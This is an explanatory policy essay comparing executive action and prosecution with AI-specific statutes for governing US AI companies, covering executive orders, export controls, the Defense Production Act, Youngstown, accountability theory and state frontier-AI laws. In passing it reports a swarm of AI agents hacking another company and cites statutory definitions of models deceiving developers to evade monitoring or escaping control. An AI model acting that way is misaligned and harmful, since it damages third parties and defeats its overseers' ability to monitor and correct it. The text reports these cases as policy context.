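# Governing AI Companies by Executive Power and Threat of Prosecution Instead of Statute

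## What a US president can do to an AI company without a new law

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote that the only control artificial intelligence needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). This claim makes one officeholder the safeguard against what AI companies might do, and leaves open who checks how he uses that position. Trump also wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, 2026). Much of that second claim is a matter of law and can be examined one power at a time.

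The executive approach to governing AI companies relies on presidential and agency action, prosecution and threats under existing law. The main alternative is the AI-specific statute, in which a legislature places duties specifically on AI developers or deployers. Several US states have passed such statutes, but Congress has passed no general one on the safety of AI systems.

Federal documents since 29 September 2026 often call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump ordered the change that day in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI covers what federal law already defines as AI. That definition, whose official text is on govinfo, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans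 set. The new name therefore applies even to a film-recommendation engine and doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Trump's 23 January 2025 order on AI, which CounselStack reprints, used the same definition under the old name.

Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", a term that outside government usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Although a president can change the terms agencies use, Kratsios had to go to Congress because only Congress can change the wording of a statute.

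### Statutes, orders and prosecutions

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. It can bind private companies directly. It stays in force until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires on a date written into it.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Vermont's legislature, notes that a president can write anything into one, but that it survives a court challenge only if it is a constitutional use of his authority. A later president can revoke it on his own. Congress can pass a law that contradicts it, but the sitting president would have to sign that law or have his veto overridden.

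Trump has used orders to end existing AI policy and to create new policy. In January 2025 he told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). That December, after some Republican legislators had failed to get a moratorium on state AI regulation through Congress, he ordered the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

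An executive order directs federal agencies, so it usually places no duty on a company by itself. The order of 2 June 2026 on AI security is typical. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, each with a responsible federal body and a due date. One task was to set up a framework under which developers give the government access to their models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that this framework is voluntary, so a developer can stay out without breaking the law.

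An agency can bind a company only by using a power that Congress gave it. An agency order is a decision made under such a power and addressed to one company or a class of companies. A company that ignores the order faces penalties. Companies can usually ask a court to review an order, but Congress has narrowed that right for some powers, including export controls.

Prosecutors charge a company or a person with having broken a criminal law that was in force at the time, and must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The executive branch decides whether to bring the case, but it does not decide the verdict.

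### The instruments

A president who wants to change what an AI company does, and has no new statute to do it with, can draw on these powers:

- *Prosecution.* The source is federal criminal law, for instance the statutes on fraud and on breaking into computers. Federal courts recognise no crime that Congress has not defined, and for most serious offences prosecutors must also prove what the accused knew or intended.
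- *Export controls.* Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country or reach foreign nationals inside it. It can do so for a single company with an is-informed letter, which names the item or activity that needs the licence. The power does not extend to a company's dealings with Americans at home.
- *Procurement and supply-chain exclusion.* The government can set conditions on what it buys, and it can shut out a supplier altogether by finding that the supplier endangers national security (a supply-chain-risk designation). The Pentagon's version of this power requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Both tools work through federal contracts, so they hurt most where a company sells to the government or to its contractors.
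- *The Defense Production Act.* This Korean War statute of 1950 lets a president make companies fill government orders ahead of others, allocate materials and facilities, and subsidise production. He must tie each use to national defence, and most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.
- *Civil enforcement.* Agencies can sue or issue orders under general law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is the likeliest to act against an AI developer. It must show deception or substantial injury to consumers, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach.
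- *Informal threats.* An official warns a company, in public or in private, without a formal order or charge. This is also called jawboning. It needs no statute, but officials may not coerce a company in order to suppress speech, as the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

Presidents can use these powers for different purposes. One of the orders in Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* concerns "unbiased" AI systems and restricts what agencies may buy. An opinion piece, The Daily Signal's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (2026), urged Trump to use procurement for safety by making testing and reporting a condition of government contracts. The FTC's ban on deceptive practices could likewise be used to press companies for more safety or to shield them from state rules. The opinion piece wanted revised FTC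 guidance that would push developers towards safety protocols, whereas the policy statement Trump had ordered was to concentrate on state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs, according to Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

The Defense Production Act is the broadest of the statutes and the hardest to assess. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that it has become a general tool of economic intervention, which administrations of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. The Act came up in February 2026 in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips,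 2026) covers that dispute.

The Act's broad reach in granting subsidies is little evidence that it could stop a dangerous model, because Congress wrote it to increase and speed up production. A government lawyer might argue that computing capacity is a "facility" and that the president may therefore allocate it away from a laboratory. That would be a new use of the Act. In *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, Phillips (2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested such Cold War powers against frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Phillips also reported in September that the Act was due to expire in December 2026.

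### Presidential power after the steel seizure

The limits on how far a president can stretch any of these instruments, or act with none of them, come largely from a 1952 Supreme Court case about steel mills. When the United Steelworkers announced a strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that lower steel production would harm the war effort and ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take control of the mills. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 allowed him instead to order the strikers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labour. The steel companies sued, and the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

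Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately. His opinion, which later courts have treated as the usual starting point, holds that a president's powers rise and fall with what Congress has done. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted the possibilities into three groups, a scheme he himself called somewhat over-simplified:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is at its maximum, since he has his own authority plus all that Congress can delegate, and anyone who attacks the act in court carries a heavy burden.
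2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own independent authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the outcome is likely to turn on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the control of Congress.

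Jackson ruled out the first group because the government conceded that no statute authorised the seizure. He ruled out the second because Congress had already laid down three procedures for such situations, and Truman had used none of them. One was in the Defense Production Act, which then included a power to requisition property. (Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so the Act today gives no power to seize an AI company.) The seizure therefore fell into the third group, and Jackson concluded that it was unlawful.

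The scheme applies fairly easily to AI. When the Commerce Department requires an export licence within the terms of its statute, the president is in the first group. If he made pre-release access to models compulsory on his own authority, with Congress silent, he would be in the second at best. If Congress enacted a procedure for blocking a dangerous model, a president who blocked one by some other route would risk being in the third. An AI-specific statute would therefore give the president firm authority inside its procedures while weakening his claim to act outside them.

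Truman's lawyers had also argued that a president must have inherent power to meet an emergency. Jackson was wary of this argument, writing that the framers knew about emergencies and probably suspected that emergency powers would tend to produce them. He pointed to Germany's Weimar constitution, which let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years. Britain had fought both world wars under something close to temporary dictatorship, but Parliament could still dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

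### Accountability, and four questions

Control by someone else is close to what scholars mean by accountability, though in political speech the word can stand for almost anything good. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

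Under this definition, an actor that chooses freely what to disclose, and to whom, is not accountable, because it has no obligation. Publishing information is not enough either, because that does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as the loss of a reputation. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens argued, the actor is only providing information.

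Four questions turn this into a test for any measure that a government takes against an AI company:

1. Was the standard known beforehand? A judgement needs something to measure conduct against, and a company can only follow a rule it knows about.
2. Who decided, and under what authority? Unless an identifiable official made the decision under an identifiable power, no one has to justify it.
3. Could the company contest it? This covers both a chance to answer before the decision and an appeal to someone independent afterwards.
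4. Could outsiders see it? Congress, courts, journalists and voters cannot question a decision they have never heard of.

An indictment does well on all four questions because the offence is in a published statute, a named prosecutor brings the charge, and the defendant answers it in open court. If an official instead phones a company's chief executive and advises against releasing a model, there may be no written standard or stated authority, and the company has no decision to appeal. Outsiders learn of the call only if someone talks. The call might still prevent a disaster, but the four questions measure only whether anyone could find out if the official was right.

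Accountability also runs in two directions here. Bovens traces the word to the reign of William I of England, who in 1085 required the property holders of his realm to render a count of their possessions. Subjects then answered to the sovereign, whereas in the modern sense authorities answer to citizens. An AI company may have to explain to an agency or a court what its systems did, and an official may have to explain to a judge, Congress or voters why he used a power against that company.

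Oversight of AI companies and oversight of the officials who govern them can exist separately. A president who forces a reckless company to withdraw a product without ever giving a reason may have dealt with the company's conduct while leaving his own unexamined. A legislature can also watch officials so closely that they do nothing, which leaves the companies answering to nobody. Even punishing a company doesn't meet Bovens's definition of accountability unless someone first heard the company's explanation and judged it.

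### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- 23 January 2025: Trump signs an order to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: The Pentagon gives Anthropic an ultimatum.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
- June 2026: The government issues an export order against two Anthropic models.
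- 14 September 2026: Trump writes that AI's only necessary guardrail is a strong president.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments; Trump signs Executive Order 14434.
- December 2026: Scheduled expiry of the Defense Production Act.

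## The case that existing law and a strong president are enough

Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 followed a week of warnings from inside the AI industry. KSL reported that two Anthropic researchers had said AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future. Jacob Coxon, a researcher associated with the company, announced he was quitting because he feared AI companies were racing to build systems they could not control, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed him that weekend.

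The next day, in Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stan, 2026, *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*). On the Monday he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In another post that day, he attributed the alarm to America's lead over every other country and ended with "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

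Trump also wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and would continue to do so. He didn't say what these were, but ABC News mentions two episodes he may have had in mind. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

Trump had described his method at more length in a June interview with the journalist Marc Caputo, transcribed in Senate Democrats' *Marc Caputo Interviews Donald Trump for The Axios Show* (2026). He said that the government hadn't liked what Anthropic was doing and that the company had so far responded responsibly to its request. He thought Anthropic might have been a threat to national security a week earlier but wasn't one now. He would consider using the Defense Production Act but wasn't sure he would have to. He expected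 AI to do far more good than harm, and said of the harm, "We are going to find the bad and we're going to stop it." This is probably the executive approach at its most attractive. The government watches, asks a company to change course when something looks dangerous, and keeps its stronger powers for companies that refuse.

### Vance and Sacks

Vice President JD Vance makes a more cautious claim. On 29 September he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026) reports that he wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, under which people can sue the makers of defective products, and to add rules later if that failed. He accepted that careful regulation can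 make people safer, but thought a massive new regime might make the problem worse.

Two weeks earlier, Vance had said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regulatory regime so that they could "make it stick" (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026). He holds that existing law is enough for now, but he seems to doubt that a president's rules would last without support from Congress.

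David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, puts the responsibility on developers. He told CBS News he thought the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asks why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission.

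AI companies don't need permission to slow down. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that carry on, and may not make the world any safer. Amodei argued in a second essay, on 30 November, that only a law can ensure that every company complies. The essay proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, a plan that Sacks called "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

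### The argument in six premises

Neither Trump nor his advisers have set the case out in full. Put together from their statements, it rests on six premises:

1. Harmful conduct by AI companies is already unlawful.
2. The executive can act faster than a legislature.
3. Rules written now will soon be wrong, because the technology changes so quickly.
4. Large companies will shape any new rules to shut out their rivals.
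5. New rules would slow American companies and so help China.
6. An elected president answers to the voters for how he uses his powers.

The worries about outdated rules, regulatory capture and China are reasons not to pass a statute, but they support leaving the companies alone as much as they support putting a president in charge of them. The argument that a president is a sufficient guardrail also depends on the claims about existing law, speed and elections.

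Much criminal law applies regardless of the tool the offender uses. Someone who breaks into a bank's computers with an AI agent commits the same offence as someone who types the commands by hand, so Congress does not need to pass a new law for each new tool. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, steal data or commit other crimes, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

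Those cases are about people who misuse AI, however, and Amodei's essay was about what the systems might do on their own. When AI agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack, prosecutors may struggle to find a person with a guilty mind. Prosecution also comes after the harm, and the June order expressly authorises no compulsory licensing or clearance of models before release. The premise therefore depends on what prosecutors can charge a developer with when no one at the company intended the result. Vance also relies on product liability, but injured people bring those suits and courts decide them, so if product liability works well, it would support the case for existing law but not for a strong president.

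A president can act faster than Congress when both want to act. By Trump's account, Anthropic went from possible threat to responsible company in about a week. Congress had passed no new AI law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, as VandeHei and Allen note. But nothing obliges a president to hurry. After revoking his predecessor's order on AI, Trump took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to ABC News.

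Under an AI-specific statute, an agency, not Congress, would react to a dangerous model. It would use powers Congress had already given it and could act as quickly as any agency does now. Speed favours the executive approach only if existing powers are strong enough for the emergency and companies do what officials ask. The June export order against Anthropic is a test of those powers, and research on threats bears on whether companies obey.

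If a legislature writes a technical threshold into a statute and gets it wrong, it has to pass another statute to correct it, whereas an official with discretion can decide the next case differently. Vance's plan to try what has worked before and then build from there would also let lawmakers learn more before they acted. Congress can avoid some of this trouble by setting the aim in the statute and leaving the details to an agency. How badly a statute ages therefore depends on its drafting, and the state laws now in force offer examples to check.

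A harder objection is that learning from failure works only when society can recover from the first failures. Vance told reporters that a machine takeover is "not gonna happen" and named hacking as the most obvious danger so far. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Waiting carries little risk and is probably sensible if Vance is right about the danger, but if Amodei is right, lawmakers would learn that they needed a rule only from the disaster it should have prevented. Much of the disagreement about law therefore depends on how bad each side expects the first serious accident to be.

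Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argues that an audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the big laboratories can absorb the cost, "especially when their product is a single model family". He wrote that auditing would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

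Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler gave part of an answer in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler's theory supports Sacks, but it conflicts with the premise of Trump's question, since rules that protect leading companies from competition are unlikely to bankrupt them.

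The fixed-cost argument does not depend on a bad motive, because rules proposed in good faith could still be too expensive for a start-up. Vance had at first called the companies' pleas for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", but a couple of days later he said that people he knew considered Amodei earnest and that this was "not about regulatory capture", Times of Oman reported.

Some people who want regulation also worry about who writes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting him set the terms while his company is ahead. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*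 (2026) reports that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology week in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Their delight fits Sacks's argument, though most businesses welcome fewer obligations.

A statute can exempt small developers, which would answer most of the objection about costs. The drawback is that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Large companies can also influence officials, not just legislators. The Accord's signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A small company can at least read a bill and object before the vote, but it may never hear what a competitor's chief executive asked for over lunch at the White House. The risk of large companies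 shaping the rules in their own favor therefore counts against a statute only if informal dealing is harder for them to influence, which depends on the thresholds in actual statutes and on who drafts voluntary commitments.

Trump and Vance both treat the race with China as a reason for restraint in regulating AI. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was leading "by a lot". A large lead could equally mean that the country has room for some caution. Altman went further and said that no competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness.

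The China argument is about burdens on American companies, but an executive order to one company can be a heavier burden than a statute. The government used existing powers to ban an Anthropic model. A president has promised never to stifle AI but also to keep stopping "potentially bad" things, so a company may not know which promise applies to its next release. Whether executive discretion burdens American companies less than statutory duties would depends largely on how predictable the orders are.

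### Hamilton on a single executive

The scholarly case for a strong president is much older than AI. In *Federalist No. 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed Constitution's choice of a single president over several, or one bound by a council. He thought good government needs "energy in the executive" to protect the country from attack, administer the laws steadily and secure liberty. This energy, he wrote, requires unity, a long enough term, adequate financial support and sufficient powers. He argued that one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group can.

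Hamilton also thought that a single executive is easier to hold responsible. When several people share a decision, each can blame the others if it goes wrong, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. This is a strength of the executive approach. If a regulator, three agencies and a panel of outside auditors all approve a model that later causes a catastrophe, voters will struggle to tell who is responsible, whereas a president who has called himself the only guardrail cannot easily blame someone else.

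But Hamilton was writing about who should carry out the laws, and he did not suggest that an energetic president could do without them. In the same essay he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature are "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there encourages deliberation and restrains the majority. His argument supports giving one official clear powers over AI in an emergency, which Congress could do by statute.

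### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the check

A modern version goes further and doubts that legal checks on presidents do much. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that James Madison's system of separated powers no longer describes American government. They say economic and security problems now move too fast for Congress and the courts. In a crisis, Congress gives the executive broad powers, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the officials who use them. Statutes meant to restrain the executive have so many exceptions and vague standards that they rarely work when it matters.

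Posner and Vermeule argue that elections, parties and public opinion still constrain presidents, and do so better than legal limits. A president gets little done unless people trust him to act in the public interest. He therefore has a reason to limit his own discretion, for example by appointing members of the other party, following the advice of independent experts or opening his decisions to scrutiny. Such steps are convincing because they would hinder a president with bad intentions. Posner and Vermeule call the fear that a weakly constrained executive will become a dictator "tyrannophobia", and argue that a country's wealth does more than its legal checks to keep it democratic.

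This theory gives the best available reason to think that a new AI statute would add little. If Congress passed one, the executive would interpret it, choose when to enforce it and find ways around it in an emergency. But Trump's posts don't meet the standard the theory sets. A president gives up nothing by saying that he is strong and smart, so the statement can't show that his intentions are good. Letting outside experts examine the case against Anthropic and publish their view would be closer to what Posner and Vermeule have in mind.

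The best-known reply is Richard Pildes's review *Law and the President* (2012) in the *Harvard Law Review*. Pildes, a law professor at New York University, objected that Posner and Vermeule separate law from politics too sharply. Voters, members of Congress and the president's own officials care whether he has acted lawfully, and he suffers more politically when they think he hasn't. Even a president who cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to obey the law, and obeying it is also one of the simplest ways to show good faith.

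If Pildes is right, political checks work partly because the law gives people a standard to appeal to. Congress has set few such standards for advanced AI. When a president blocks a model or allows a dangerous one, his critics can say he chose badly, but they often can't say he broke a rule. That makes them easier for him to ignore.

### Whether an elected president answers to the voters

Hamilton's argument and Posner and Vermeule's both depend heavily on elections. Voters chose Trump, but they did not elect Amodei or the staff of a regulatory agency. Politicians also can't safely ignore voters' concerns about AI, which was an active political issue before the midterm elections of November 2026. The Associated Press reported that many voters opposed new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education.

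But a voter has only one vote for president and opinions on many subjects. Someone who dislikes how Trump treats AI companies but likes his policies on immigration and taxes will probably still support him, and he will not learn of their objection from that vote. Voters may also be moved by issues that have little to do with these decisions. For example, people can oppose a nearby data centre without having judged whether the government was right to ban a model. And the next presidential election was 26 months away at the time of the September posts, while Amodei was talking about dangers within 6–12 months.

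Trump cannot stand in that election because the Twenty-second Amendment, in force since 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Hamilton opposed such limits in *Federalist No. 72*, partly because a president who cannot win another term has less incentive to behave well. When Caputo suggested in June that presidents weaken after their last midterm, Trump replied that he didn't think about it and just did his job.

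Some evidence suggests that Hamilton was right about incentives. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), used audits of Brazilian towns and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors who had reached their limit of two consecutive terms. Embezzlement in a small town is very different from AI policy in the White House, and a second-term president still has reasons to stay popular. He needs votes in Congress, and he may care about his party, his successor and his place in history. But these reasons are weaker than the prospect of losing office, and none is specific to AI.

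Voters can also judge a president only on what they can see. Trump told them that he had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, but they could not tell from his post whether the things were bad, whether he had stopped them or whether a milder step would have been enough. Hamilton counted secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, but his argument about responsibility assumes that the public can find out what the executive did. A president who quietly decides not to act is even harder to judge, because there may be nothing to notice.

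*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared Brazilian towns where the government published audits before the 2004 elections with towns where it published them afterwards. Voters who learned of corruption before the election punished the mayors responsible, and did so more where a local radio station could spread the news. Elections can therefore discipline officials for particular decisions, but in Brazil they did so after auditors outside the mayors' control had examined the accounts. American voters who want to judge how a president has used his power over AI companies need similar independent scrutiny, most likely from Congress, the courts and the press.

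## The case for AI-specific statutes, and what those in force require

If Pildes is right, people need a law to judge a president by. Supporters of AI-specific statutes make a similar argument about companies. They want a legislature to set out a developer's duties in advance, before anything goes wrong, so that the developer can follow them and others can tell whether it did.

### Fuller's principles of legality

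In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used the story of an imaginary king, Rex, to explain why rules need this form. Rex sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. He can't write general rules, so he decides each dispute as it comes, and his subjects see no pattern in the decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. Later he offers to settle each year's disputes with the benefit of hindsight, and his subjects complain that they need to know the rules before they act. When he finally publishes a good code, he ignores it in his own judgments.

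Fuller drew eight principles from Rex's failures. Two of them, that rules should not contradict one another or demand the impossible, matter less here. The other six bear directly on how a government deals with AI companies:

- *Rules should be general.* California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US state law on the safety of frontier models, covers every developer above a certain size. An is-informed letter names one company.
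- *Rules should be public.* Anyone can read a statute, but the Commerce Department does not normally publish its is-informed letters.
- *Rules should be prospective.* They should govern what people do after the rule appears. California's governor signed SB 53 three months before it took effect. The law also asks the officials who review its thresholds to consider whether developers can tell, before they train a model, that the law will cover them.
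- *Rules should be clear.* Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first version of her state's law in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought it closer to California's.
- *Rules should be stable.* A legislature has to pass a second statute to change the first, which takes more effort than revoking an executive order. New York still managed to rewrite its law before it took effect.
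- *Officials should apply rules as written.* Drafting can do least about this one. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to sue a developer that breaks the law, but doesn't oblige him to.

Fuller saw these principles as a kind of exchange, in which a government asks people to follow its published rules and assures them that it will judge them by those rules. A company that changes its plans after a phone call from an official gets no such assurance, and may receive a different demand next week.

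In the book's second edition (1969), Fuller contrasted law with managerial direction, in which a superior tells subordinates how to carry out his purposes. A manager's instructions must also be clear and reasonably consistent, but they need not be general. Much of the executive approach resembles management. Fuller accepted that some government tasks don't suit fixed rules, and gave the allocation of air routes and broadcasting licences as examples. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release might be another. If so, his argument would give little support to a statute that specified the answer in advance, but it would still support one that specified who decides and by what procedure.

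The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a different difficulty in a 1965 review, pointing out that poisoners also have principles of good practice, and that following them doesn't make poisoning moral. Similarly, a statute can be general, public and clear without protecting anyone. So whether the AI statutes are worth having depends on what they make companies and officials do.

### Information before harm

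Prosecutors usually act after an offence, but a statute can require a company to disclose information while there is still time to use it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, including models it has not released to the public.

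The leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislature acted because it believed that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The law also forbids developers from punishing employees who work on safety for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the problem SB 53 tries to solve as an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues support this approach but say California needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models and make sure companies report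 enough about serious incidents.

The second of those worries looks justified. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Any other incident must involve harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Unless that attack involved such deception or did enormous damage, OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53, although lawmakers would want to hear about that kind of event.

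A statute can also bind officials. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports and publish anonymised totals each year. In New York, officials must hold a hearing before they fine a developer for failing to file a disclosure statement. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Before it fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response.

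None of these laws binds the US president. The three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and a state could hardly tell a president how to use federal powers anyway. The argument that statutes restrain officials as well as companies therefore mostly supports an act of Congress.

### Who wants statutes in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketches a federal law with five elements:

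1. requirements to assess risks;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with much the same access as its employees;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
5. pacing of frontier development as a whole.

The government would be able to block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it can stop, and other companies are not obliged to follow its example.

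In June, Amodei wrote that Trump's executive order should go further and require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026). An order could not have imposed that requirement on every developer without a statute behind it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

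The letter from AI company employees had wider support but asked for less. More than 1,200 people at leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Such tools would be useful under a statute, a treaty or an executive order. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want governments to be able to slow AI down, but weaker evidence that they want Congress to legislate.

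In a letter of 16 September to the leaders of the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the standards. Existing state laws don't go that far, since each developer writes the framework it must follow.

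### Four laws compared

The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed in July 2026. Both laws take most of their definitions from California's. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing power that went into it.

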